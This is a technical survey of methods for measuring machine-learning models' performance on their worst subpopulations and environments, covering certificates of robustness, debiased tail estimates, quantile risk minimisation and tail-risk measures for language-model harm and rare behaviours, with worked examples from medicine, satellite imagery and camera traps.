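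A developer may find it easier to say what performance is acceptable than to say how small a subpopulation matters. Li and colleagues therefore define a certificate of robustness, α\*, as the smallest share of the population at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. A smaller α\* is better because the guarantee then covers smaller subpopulations.

If the help desk requires 80% accuracy, Model 1's certificate is 0.5. This means Model 1 will be at least 80% accurate on any part of the help desk's traffic that makes up at least half of all queries and differs from the rest only in its mix of environments. Model 2 meets the requirement for subpopulations of every size because it scores at least 80% in all three environments.

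The certificate can depend heavily on the requirement. If the help desk requires 81%, Model 2's certificate rises from zero to 0.12, because its score on fraud reports is exactly 80. At 87%, Model 1 has a certificate of 0.94, while Model 2 has none because even its overall average is below 87%. The certificate also doesn't show how bad the results are below α\*. Model 1 would have the same certificate if it scored 50 on both faults and fraud reports and 100 on billing questions, provided the mix were suitably different. An evaluator should therefore publish the curve beside the certificate.

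Li and colleagues suggest that developers who prefer to fix α in advance base it on the size of a recognised group. In a medical dataset described below, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up about 5% of the patients. Setting α to 5% covers that group and every other subpopulation at least as large that the chosen attributes can distinguish.

### Estimating the curve from test data

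With three environments and plenty of cases in each, the evaluator can calculate the curve directly from the group averages. This doesn't work when Z includes age, income or a long medical history, because hardly any two people share the same values. The test then gives one actual loss for each combination of attributes, and the evaluator has to estimate the average loss that similar people would have. Li and colleagues do this in four steps:

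1. Divide the test cases into several folds and set one aside. On the others, train a second model to predict the evaluated model's loss from Z.
2. Find the cutoff that separates the worst α share of predicted losses. Then apply the predictor to the fold set aside and calculate the tail average of its predictions.
3. Compare the actual and predicted losses of the tail cases in that fold, and add the average difference to the estimate.
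4. Repeat the process with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

Written as a formula, the estimate from one fold is

W̃(α) = min over η of { η + mean[(μ̂(Z) − η)₊] / α } + mean[τ̂(Z) · (ℓ − μ̂(Z))]

where μ̂(Z) is the predicted loss, ℓ is the actual loss, and τ̂(Z) is 1/α for cases at or above the cutoff and zero for the rest. The last term is the correction from the third step.

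Suppose the predictor predicts a loss of 40 for Model 1 on fraud reports when the loss is really 50. At α = 0.1, the uncorrected estimate is 40. The fraud reports in the other fold have an average loss of 50, which is 10 more than predicted, so the correction raises the estimate to 50. Statisticians call this debiasing because it removes the part of the error that is proportional to the predictor's mistakes.

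After the correction, the estimate is close to the actual average loss in new data among the cases that the predictor expected to be worst. The remaining error comes from picking the wrong cases. If the predictor mistakes some technical faults for the worst queries, the corrected estimate will on average be too low and make the model look safer than it is, because the true worst subpopulation has a higher loss than any other of the same size.

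Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) independently developed a similar method. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, they warn that many machine-learning methods smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which can make them underestimate the loss in a small region where it is very high.

Li and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test cases, even if the predictor's error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/3). With eight times as much data, an error proportional to n^(−1/3) falls by half, while one proportional to 1/√n falls by about 65%. This result gives a confidence interval at one chosen α, but a claim about the whole curve needs a wider, simultaneous band. The estimate of α\* doesn't include the correction, so it has less protection against a poor predictor.

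### Why small subpopulations need more data

Li and colleagues' bounds on the error contain a factor of 1/α, so halving the subpopulation doubles them. The factor is there because the predictor's mistakes may be concentrated in the tail. An average mistake of 1 point across the population could come from mistakes of 10 points in the worst tenth and none elsewhere.

Sampling noise also grows as α falls, because the tail contains about αn cases, though it usually grows more slowly. Model 1's margin of error is nearly 10 points on the 100 fraud reports, its worst tenth of queries, and about 2 points on all 1,000 queries.

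No method can avoid this problem altogether. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves that any estimate of a tail average has a worst-case error at least on the order of 1/√(αn), where α is the fraction of cases in the tail and n is the total number of cases. Measuring the worst 5% to a given precision can therefore take 20 times as many cases as measuring the ordinary average. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, notes that an estimate for the worst 1% depends mainly on the worst 1% of the sampled outcomes. In a test with 500 tasks, that is five tasks. The paper advises companies to fix the loss, the tail size and the acceptable limit before looking at the results, because otherwise they could easily pick a tail size at which the system passes.

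Missing outcomes can be a worse problem than scarce ones, because collecting more records of the same kind won't supply them. If the help desk learns whether an answer was right only when a customer complains, it may have little information about customers who gave up. *Hidden Tails* requires an explicit limit on how far missing outcomes may differ from observed ones, then calculates bounds on the tail average that hold within that limit.

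### The dispute over debiasing

Both teams took their correction from *Robust Causal Inference Under Covariate Shift via Worst-Case Subpopulation Treatment Effects* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020). Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues applied it incorrectly and that the resulting estimate is not debiased.

The two teams disagree about how to estimate the cutoff, η. Li and colleagues' formula finds the best cutoff on the held-out fold. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cutoff on the other folds, along with the predicted losses, and insert that value into the formula. Li and colleagues say that this introduces a second source of error that needs its own correction, and that the proof of Subbaswamy and colleagues' main theorem is therefore mistaken.

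This objection looks too strong. Subbaswamy and colleagues define the cutoff as the value that minimises the formula, and near the minimum of a smooth curve a small sideways step makes very little difference. Suppose conditional losses are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and α is 0.1. The true cutoff is 90 and the tail average is 95. If the evaluator uses a cutoff of 90 − d instead, the formula gives

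95 + d²/20

An error of 1 point in the cutoff changes the result by 0.05, and an error of 2 points changes it by 0.2. Doubling the error in the cutoff quadruples the change in the result, so there is no first-order error to correct. Both methods use the same adjustment for wrongly predicted losses. The two papers' expressions for the large-sample variance also match once we translate the notation and let all the attributes vary.

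So the two estimates should agree closely when there is enough data and the losses vary smoothly around the cutoff. This doesn't show that every step of the disputed proof is right. The smoothness condition fails when Z has only a few values, as at the help desk, because a whole environment can fall exactly at the cutoff. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this by adding a little random noise to the predicted losses.

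### Warfarin doses

Li and colleagues tried their method on models that predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and doctors usually find it by trial and error. In earlier research, a linear model had predicted doses better on average than several more complicated methods. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether its simplicity made it less accurate for unusual patients.

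They compared four methods on records of 4,788 patients: linear regression, ridge regression (a variant that discourages large coefficients), and two methods that combine many decision trees (random forests and XGBoost). The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose. Z included every recorded feature, including genetic markers, other medicines and existing conditions.

The linear model's curve stayed close to the others at every size examined, down to α = 5%, so these curves give a hospital that prefers a simple model no reason to switch. But all four models did badly on the worst 5% of patients, with losses up to six times the average. The highest possible ratio is 20, which would mean that those patients accounted for the entire loss.

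A better model might not remove the sixfold difference in loss, because some patients' doses may depend on things their records leave out. The similar curves for all four models fit that explanation, though the models could also share a weakness. Either way, a doctor has good reason to be more cautious with predictions for patients in the tail.

### Satellite images from later years

Li and colleagues' other experiment tested whether the curve predicts performance on new data, which the warfarin study couldn't do because it compared models on one dataset. The experiment used the land-use task from the WILDS collection, in which a model assigns a satellite image to one of 62 categories. The researchers drew the curves from 11,483 images taken up to 2013, which the models had not trained on, and checked the curves against 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

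Three of the four models were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. DenseNet ERM then learned the land-use task by ordinary training, while DenseNet IRM was trained with an extra penalty meant to discourage relying on patterns that hold in only some settings. DPN-68 had a different architecture. The fourth, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

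All four had an accuracy of about 60% on the older images. Judged by average loss, DenseNet IRM was the best. But on the worst-subpopulation curve, with Z containing location, date and the other information attached to each image, the CLIP model did much better than the other three, and its advantage grew as α fell. These are the results on both sets of images:

| | Accuracy, to 2013 | Loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Loss, 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
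|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

The CLIP model, which was selected using the curve, had the highest accuracy and lowest loss on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where every model was least accurate. A developer who had picked DenseNet IRM for its low average loss would have chosen the least accurate model overall.

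The differences in loss are more striking than those in accuracy. In Africa, DenseNet ERM was 5 points less accurate than the CLIP model, but its loss was 76% higher. The loss was cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, so much of the difference in the curves may have come from overconfidence. Overconfidence matters more to someone who relies on the model's predicted probabilities than to someone who uses only its top answer.

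Four models are too few to show that the curve generally predicts future performance well, since picking one at random would find the best model a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker still because three of the models shared the same kind of initial training, and Li and colleagues included the CLIP model because others had already found it robust. A developer who had read that research could have picked it without drawing a curve. The experiment does show that models with nearly equal accuracy can have very different tails, and that choosing by average loss can select the wrong one. A convincing test of prediction would need many more models and a comparison with simpler guides, such as a table of results by region.

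The theory also did not guarantee the agreement with later years. The curve covers only subpopulations of the images the researchers tested, and a new building style or camera could produce images unlike any of them.

### A second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead checked their version of the curve against results from another hospital. Their method lets the evaluator hold some attributes fixed while others change. They used it to estimate how well a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would perform if doctors changed how often they ordered a laboratory test. The worst subpopulation had to match the whole population's mix of ages and other demographic features, and its rate of sepsis.

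The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, with 10,000 patients reserved for the evaluation. Doctors there ordered the test for 11% of patients, while a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had an ordering rate of 23% when its share was 0.39. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was about the same as its actual accuracy in the second hospital.

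This is better evidence than a ranking of four models, because it compares a predicted level with a measured one. But it comes from a single hospital, and the researchers needed that hospital's ordering rate to know which point on the curve to read. High accuracy is also easy to achieve when a disease is rare. Since 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

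The curve also showed that a second model, which the researchers had trained to be less sensitive to ordering habits, did significantly better than the first at subpopulation shares of 0.1 and below. The first model still beat qSOFA, a simple warning score that doctors already use, on each of the first model's worst subpopulations. For a hospital deciding whether to replace qSOFA, this comparison matters more than how far the first model's curve falls.

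*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) argues that such worst cases can be too pessimistic, because even moderate values of α allow implausible patterns. If doctors order a test for 11% of patients of every kind, the worst tenth could consist entirely of tested patients, which is unlikely in practice because few hospitals test everyone. The paper instead describes possible changes with a few adjustable parameters and looks for the worst result within chosen limits. This rules out strange cases, but the evaluator has to know what form the change will take. The curve requires only a minimum subpopulation size, so it is more suitable when nobody knows what will change.

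### Choosing the attributes

The curve depends on the choice of Z, just as a worst-group score depends on the list of groups. If Z contains nothing that distinguishes one query from another, Model 1's curve is flat at 87.5. In the earlier example of a service that scores 95 or 65 depending on the combination of region and age, a curve based on region alone is flat at 80. With both region and age in Z, worst-case accuracy is 65 for every share up to one half. The evaluator doesn't have to know beforehand which combinations matter, but must include the attributes that form them.

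If Z contains everything, including the correct answer and the details of each case, a subpopulation can consist entirely of errors. Model 1 gets 12.5% of queries wrong, so its worst tenth would have an accuracy of zero. For shares α above 12.5%, its worst-case accuracy would be 1 − 0.125/α, which depends only on its overall error rate. At α = 0.3, Model 1 would score 58.3% and Model 2 would score 56.0%. Model 1 would lead or tie at every size, and the curve would no longer show its weakness on fraud reports.

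*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes a tail average of individual losses from a tail average of expected losses. The first treats high losses alike whether they are scattered over many kinds of case or concentrated on one that the model always mishandles. The second reflects only concentrated losses, because taking expectations first averages out the scattered ones. Fairness research generally uses expected losses because it examines whether some people can expect worse service than others.

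Individual losses are the right choice when a single severe failure matters, whoever suffers it. A workflow that fails badly on one run in 100 has a problem even if every group of users faces the same risk. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) applies the tail average to repeated runs of a language-model workflow that usually answers correctly but may occasionally make a serious numerical error. Each run takes several model calls, so the method directs more of the testing to steps that have a large effect on the estimated tail.

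Between the extremes, a detailed Z can make chance errors look like a weak subpopulation. Suppose a model is exactly 87.5% accurate on every kind of query, and the attributes divide a large test into cells of ten cases. Some cells will contain three or four errors by chance. If the evaluator takes the cell averages at face value, the worst tenth of cells will have an average accuracy of about 67%. On new cases from those cells, the model would average about 87.5%. The estimation procedure therefore uses one part of the data to identify the tail and another to measure accuracy on it.

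The best choice of Z is therefore a set of attributes that the evaluator has reason to care about and enough data to learn from. In the satellite experiment, adding the correct land-use category to Z made every model's curve considerably worse, because some categories are much harder than others. Whether the category belongs in Z depends on whether the mix of categories could change in the future. Li and colleagues also suggest replacing category names with numerical representations of their meaning, so that the predictor can apply what it learns about one category to similar ones.

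Even with a good Z, the curve alone doesn't show who is in the tail. Evaluators can inspect the cases that the predictor ranks as worst. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, addresses how to systematically find groups of patients for whom a medical model may underperform.

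### Who loses when one model replaces another

Comparing two models' worst-subpopulation curves doesn't show which users would get worse results after a switch. Model 2's curve is above Model 1's at every share below 0.9, but switching from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers accuracy by 7 points on billing questions, which are 70% of the traffic. The curves don't show this drop because each one measures a model on its own hardest cases.

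The evaluator can answer the question about switching by applying the tail average to the difference between the models' scores. The worst average change is −7 points for every share up to 0.7 and −0.7 points for the whole population. Jeong and Namkoong use this approach to find the subpopulation of a given size that benefits least from a medical treatment or social policy.

The effect of a treatment on an individual is never observable, because nobody both receives and goes without the same treatment. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, therefore uses average effects among similar people to bound how badly the worst-affected share could fare. In a study of a hypothetical change to job-search counselling in France, a small overall benefit came with harm to a substantial subpopulation. Individual effects are easier to observe when comparing AI models, since an evaluator can usually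 give both models the same query.

### Links to coherent risk measures

An evaluator who wants one number can average the curve over several sizes. Giving half the weight to all queries and half to the worst tenth produces 68.75 for Model 1 and 83.4 for Model 2. Model 2 scores higher whenever the worst tenth gets more than about 2.3% of the weight.

Such averages belong to a well-known family in finance, the coherent risk measures. A measure of loss is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

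- Blending two patterns of loss never gives a higher risk than the same blend of their separate risks.
- A model whose loss is at least as high in every case has at least as high a risk.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds the same amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.

Li and colleagues show that, under mild technical conditions, any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of losses is the highest of some set of weighted averages of the curve. This restates a known theorem in terms of subpopulations. Quantile risk is not coherent, because it can break the condition on blending.

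The theorem implies that if one model's curve is better at every size, every measure of this kind rates that model at least as good, so people don't have to settle how much weight the tail deserves. This can happen even when neither model dominates the other. The third model from the discussion of weight sweeps, which scores 90, 82 and 60, beats Model 2 on billing questions. But Model 2's worst-case accuracy is higher at every α, so no coherent measure of this kind rates the third model higher on the help desk's current traffic.

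However, because the curve depends only on the distribution of losses, it does not show which users the model serves badly. Suppose a model scores 50 for one tenth of its users and 95 for everyone else. Its curve is the same whether the lower-scoring tenth are people who type in lower case or speakers of a language that a public service must support by law.

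## Quantiles of performance across environments

A worst-subpopulation curve describes the population that the evaluator tested. A hospital considering a diagnostic system was probably not one of the test sites, so it needs to know how well the system is likely to work in a new place. The evaluator can treat the tested hospitals as a sample of all hospitals and report the error that 90% of them stay at or below.

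Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) proposed this approach in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* for models that must work in environments absent from their training data. They rejected the two usual targets, average and worst-case performance, because a model with a good average can still do badly in many environments, and a model built for the worst conceivable environment sacrifices too much performance elsewhere to guard against something that will rarely happen.

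Their approach assumes that environments come from a probability distribution, although nobody has to know what it is. A system's risk in an environment is its average loss there. If R is the risk in a randomly drawn environment, the quantile risk at level q is

Q(q) = the smallest t for which P(R ≤ t) ≥ q

At q = 1, the quantile is the worst-case performance, ignoring environments with zero probability. At q = 0.5, it is the median. The mean does not correspond to a fixed value of q, and it equals the median only for some distributions, such as symmetric ones.

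### Ten hospitals with the same quantile

Suppose evaluators test two systems in the same ten hospitals. In nine of them, both systems have error rates of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10%. In the tenth, System X's error rate is 12% and System Y's is 60%.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% quantile | 6% | 6% |
| 90% quantile | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Tail average, worst 20% | 11% | 35% |
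| Worst hospital | 12% | 60% |

The 90% quantile marks where the worst tenth begins, so it stays at 10% however badly a system does in the tenth hospital. The tail average includes every result in that worst tenth, so it separates the two systems. Even the plain mean separates them better than the quantile does, and System Y's mean is higher than its 90% quantile.

A quantile can also get worse when a risk is spread across environments. Suppose System Y has an error rate of 60% in the tenth of ten hospitals and 10% in the rest, while System Z has an error rate of 60% in the ninth and 10% in the rest. Each system has a 90% quantile of 10%. If every hospital sends half its patients to each system, the error rate is 35% in the ninth and tenth hospitals and 10% in the other eight. The 90% quantile rises to 35%, even though the highest error rate in any hospital falls from 60% to 35%.

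A quantile's insensitivity to the worst results is sometimes useful. The WILDS collection includes thousands of reviewers, and the worst result among them may be a fluke. With ten hospitals and plenty of patients in each, the worst hospital's result is more likely to be a real failure that a buyer would want to see.

A quantile across hospitals normally counts each hospital once, whatever its size. Suppose System Y meets a 10% limit in nine out of ten hospitals, but the tenth treats 40% of all patients. System Y then meets the limit in hospitals that treat only 60% of patients. An evaluator who reports a quantile has therefore also chosen a weighting, and should state whether the quantile is taken over hospitals or patients.

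### Camera traps, molecules and coloured digits

Eastwood and colleagues turned quantile risk into a training method, empirical quantile risk minimisation (EQRM). It measures the model's risk in each training environment, fits a smooth curve to the results, and adjusts the model to lower the risk at the chosen quantile, q. The curve extends beyond the highest observed risk. As q approaches 1, the method heavily penalises any spread in risk between environments, which pushes the model towards equal risk in all of them.

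Their main test used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with each camera as an environment. The models learned to recognise 182 animal species from 243 cameras and then faced 48 new ones. These are some of the risks on the new cameras, where lower is better:

| Training method | Mean | 50% quantile | 75% quantile | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
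| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, q = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, q = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, q = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

One summary isn't enough to compare ordinary training with IRM, which penalises reliance on patterns that hold in only some environments. Ordinary training is better on the mean, the median and the worst camera, but IRM is better at the 75% and 90% quantiles. Group DRO, which minimises risk on the worst training group, has a higher risk than ordinary training on its worst new camera.

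EQRM with q set to 0.9 beat ordinary training in every column, although in theory a method that targets the tail should usually lose some average performance. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be unrepresentative, and note that WILDS test environments tend to be harder than the training ones. Training for a particular quantile gave the lowest risk at that quantile when q was 0.9 or 0.99, but not when it was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

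A second test, on predicting molecular properties, had far more environments, with 44,930 for training and 43,793 for testing. Ordinary training had the lowest mean risk, at 0.051, compared with 0.053 for EQRM with q at 0.99. EQRM had slightly lower risk at the 90% quantile (0.11 against 0.13) and much lower risk in the worst environment (7.16 against 16.04). But environments averaged only 3.6 molecules each, so the worst-environment result may reflect one or two molecules. The published quantiles for IRM and group DRO on this test are identical to their wildlife figures, which must be a mistake, so only the comparison with ordinary training is usable.

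In a third test, models sorted handwritten digits into low and high. The digits' colour predicted the answer in both training environments, but this relationship was reversed in the test environment. Ordinary training scored 27.9%, and EQRM scored 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model that never saw the colours. EQRM's score fell to 53.4% without an initial period of ordinary training. With only two training environments, q set how cautious EQRM was but couldn't be a real estimate of how often the model would succeed.

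### What a few environments can show

With results from ten hospitals, the formula for quantile risk gives the highest observed risk for every q above 0.9, so the data alone can't distinguish the 95% quantile from the 99% quantile. On five other datasets, which have four or six environments each, Eastwood and colleagues report only average accuracy, because they consider a comparison of quantiles meaningless with so few environments. EQRM averaged 64.1% on those datasets, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for CORAL, a rival method.

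Even the 90% quantile is uncertain with ten hospitals. If the evaluator picks them at random, there is about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten come from the better 90% of hospitals, so that even the highest observed risk is below the true 90% quantile. To be 95% sure that the highest observed risk is at least as high as the true quantile, the evaluator needs 29 hospitals for the 90% quantile, 59 for the 95% quantile and 299 for the 99% quantile.

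Testing more patients in the same ten hospitals doesn't solve this. In Eastwood and colleagues' theorem on the accuracy of estimated quantiles, one error term shrinks as the number of cases in each environment grows, and the other shrinks only as the number of environments grows.

An evaluator can estimate quantiles beyond the data by assuming a shape for the tail, but the estimates then depend on that shape. If System X's ten error rates come from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the 99% quantile is about 13.1%. If their logarithms are normally distributed instead, it is about 15.3%. The two estimates of the 99.9% quantile are 15.0% and 19.9%. Ten hospitals are too few to tell which shape is right. The smooth curve in EQRM involves a similar assumption, because the amount of smoothing determines how far the tail extends past the worst observed result.

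### Whether new environments resemble the tested ones

A 90% quantile means that a new hospital has a 90% chance of doing at least that well only if the tested hospitals and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this condition rarely holds, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data to suit the claim. A developer could pick 100 US hospitals at random, train the system on their data for the desired quantile, and then deploy it across the country. This would support a claim about existing US hospitals, but not about hospitals that open later or in other countries.

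Results from the training environments are also likely to look too good. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, point out that a model will usually have lower risk in the environments it learned from than in others, so they look for a model whose average risk is low in the training environments and, with high probability, close to its average risk in new ones. Their analysis allows training environments to be correlated with one another, but assumes that they are independent of the new environments and come from the same distribution.

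Dong and colleagues' target is also weaker in that it concerns the average across new environments, so a model could meet it and still fail in one hospital out of ten. Their method averaged 71.2% on seven datasets, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training, but the comparison didn't include EQRM. A simpler way for an evaluator to avoid overestimating performance from training results is to calculate the quantile only from environments the developer never used, as Eastwood and colleagues did with the 48 new cameras.

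*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) cites a more basic objection from the statistician Peter Walley. Anyone who has a probability distribution over environments can use it to average them into a single distribution over cases. Assuming a distribution over environments is then no different from the ordinary assumption that training cases and later cases come from the same source, and it doesn't represent real ignorance about where a system will operate.

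This is a good reason not to treat the quantile as protection against the unknown, but the quantile still has a use. The averaged distribution describes a patient from a random hospital, while a hospital that buys the system will have the same environment every day. Its manager can reasonably ask how likely the system is to be a bad match for that hospital, even if every probability is known.

### Letting the operator choose the degree of caution

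Singh and colleagues argue that the developer shouldn't choose q, or the size of the tail. In their example, an engineer trains a medical model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. A doctor who knows the local patients may want the best average result, while one in an unfamiliar setting may want protection against the worst results. The engineer usually can't ask them, and a model trained for one preference may suit other users badly.

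Singh and colleagues' solution is a model with two inputs, the case and a setting λ that the operator chooses at deployment. The model's objective at each λ is a tail average of its risks across the training environments. This average covers all environments equally when λ is 0, the worst 10% when λ is 0.9, and only the very worst as λ approaches 1. They considered letting operators set any weights, but decided that such weights would be hard to interpret and that operators might favour environments where the model already does well.

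Training a single model for all values of λ at once is difficult because a change that helps at one setting can hurt at another. At each step, the algorithm searches for the mix of settings with the shortest combined gradient. In theory, a small enough step along that gradient makes the model no worse at any setting and better at some. In practice, the algorithm estimates the mix from a sample of settings.

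Singh and colleagues judged each model by its maximum regret, its largest shortfall at any setting compared with a model trained specifically for that setting. They first used artificial data with 250 training environments. Input and output were positively related in about half of them and negatively related in the rest. The adjustable model's maximum regret was 0.87, compared with 2.01 for a model trained for the worst case and 6.18 for one trained for the average. On records of hourly bicycle rentals, the figures were 0.42, 0.66 and 4.81, in the same order.

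The bicycle test had only four training environments, the seasons of one year. Averaging over the worst quarter of them or less gives the result for the worst season, so every λ from 0.75 upwards had the same meaning. The data therefore supported only a few distinct levels of caution, although λ appears continuous.

In a version of the coloured-digit test with ten training environments, the adjustable model scored 95.8% where colour predicted the answer in the usual direction, 69.5% where colour was uninformative and 70.3% where the relation was reversed. In the same three cases, ordinary training scored 96.1%, 59.2% and 28.3%, and EQRM scored 67.8%, 69.1% and 72.1%. However, the adjustable model needed a low λ for the first result and a high λ for the other two, so an operator who expected the usual relation and met the reversed one would not have got 70.3%.

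Singh and colleagues note that operators may not know how risk-averse they are, or may be unable to express it as a number, and that training for a continuous range of settings takes more computation. The first problem also applies to published results, because readers of a worst-subpopulation curve or a plot of quantiles still need some way to decide how cautious to be.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give language models a similar dial. Their tail is the worst share of a model's possible responses to the same prompt, rather than the worst share of environments. They trained a small model at five tail sizes, from 10% to 90%, and tested it at four sizes in between. On a safety test where higher scores are better, it scored 8.54 for the worst 20% of responses, compared with 8.58 for a model trained for that tail. An untrained model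 that was only told in its prompt how cautious to be scored 0.98.

The dial added little on that test, though. A cautious model, trained only for the worst 10% of responses, scored 8.48 for the worst 20% and 9.14 for the worst 80%, while the adjustable model scored 8.54 and 9.19. These gaps are smaller than the variation between training runs. The dial seemed to help more on a test of writing positive film reviews, where the cautious model scored 0.79 for the worst 80% and the adjustable model scored 0.90, although those results also varied a lot between runs.

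### Tails over prompts

Most work on tail risk in language models measures it across prompts or answers instead of environments. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Its main measure is a tail average, the mean harm on each model's worst 5% of prompts (about 45). Those prompts could come from one topic or from twenty.

Three AI judges rated each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. SHARP converts the ratings into four harm scores between 0 and 1 and combines them as

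L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

A response with a harm of 0.5 on all four counts has an L of 2.77. One with a harm of 0.9 on a single count and zero on the others has an L of 2.30. These are some of the results:

| | Mean harm | Mean harm, worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
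| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Abhishek and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that models with similar means can differ more than twofold in the tail. Whenever one model's tail figure is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times the other's. On these prompts, ranking all 11 models by the mean instead of the tail changes the order of only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mean doesn't show how bad the worst responses were, however.

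Most of the differences between models were larger than chance would explain, since 80% of pairs remained distinguishable when the researchers resampled the prompts. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the tested models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first. But the judges didn't know which model had written each response, and the ranking by tail harm was stable when the researchers left judges out. A model can get a low harm score by refusing to answer, so the ranking doesn't show which model is most useful at an acceptable level of harm.

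Other researchers try to keep the tail below a limit. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a family of measures that includes the mean, the quantile and the tail average:

R = ∫ Q(p) dψ(p)

Here Q(p) is the loss at quantile p, and ψ distributes a total weight of 1 over the quantiles. Equal weight on all quantiles gives the mean loss, all the weight on one gives the loss at that quantile, and equal weight on those above 0.9 gives the mean loss in the worst 10% of environments.

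Their method filters a model's answers with a cheap automatic score, such as a toxicity rating, after checking that score against human judgements:

1. Generate many answers to each of a sample of prompts, and have people rate them.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep the answers whose automatic score is below it, and record the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
3. Estimate the tail risk of these worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
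4. Choose the highest cutoff at which the total stays within the limit, provided it also does so at every lower cutoff.

If the limit is 0.25 and cutoffs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give totals of 0.18, 0.24 and 0.29, the method selects 0.4. In use, the model keeps generating answers until one scores below 0.4. If the sample is large enough, the true tail risk stays within the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This holds even if the automatic score is a poor guide to human judgement, but the filter then rejects more answers, so each accepted one takes more computation.

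Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, an older open model. The method kept the tail average within every limit they tried, and needed fewer attempts per answer than two versions that were more conservative. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it supplied the automatic score.

The guarantee covers a tail over prompts, answers and ratings together, and holds only if new prompts come from the same distribution as the sample. It does not apply to each environment separately. If 2% of prompts are in Yoruba and the model's answers to them are all toxic, the average over the worst 10% of prompts could still be within the limit, because the answers to the other 8% might be mild.

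### Rare behaviours and the number of queries

For very rare failures, the relevant quantile depends on how much people use the system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), led by researchers at Anthropic, starts from the probability that a given query produces a particular bad behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Out of n queries, typically about one comes from the riskiest 1/n of the query distribution. An evaluation with 1,000 queries therefore reaches the riskiest 0.1%, but the risk in a deployment with 100,000 queries depends on the riskiest 0.001%, which the evaluation probably didn't sample.

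To extrapolate beyond the evaluation, Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that at high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it.

Suppose the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries is a probability p of 0.01%, and the threshold for the riskiest 0.1% is 0.1%. A tenfold increase in queries then reduces −ln p by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.56%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2.1%.

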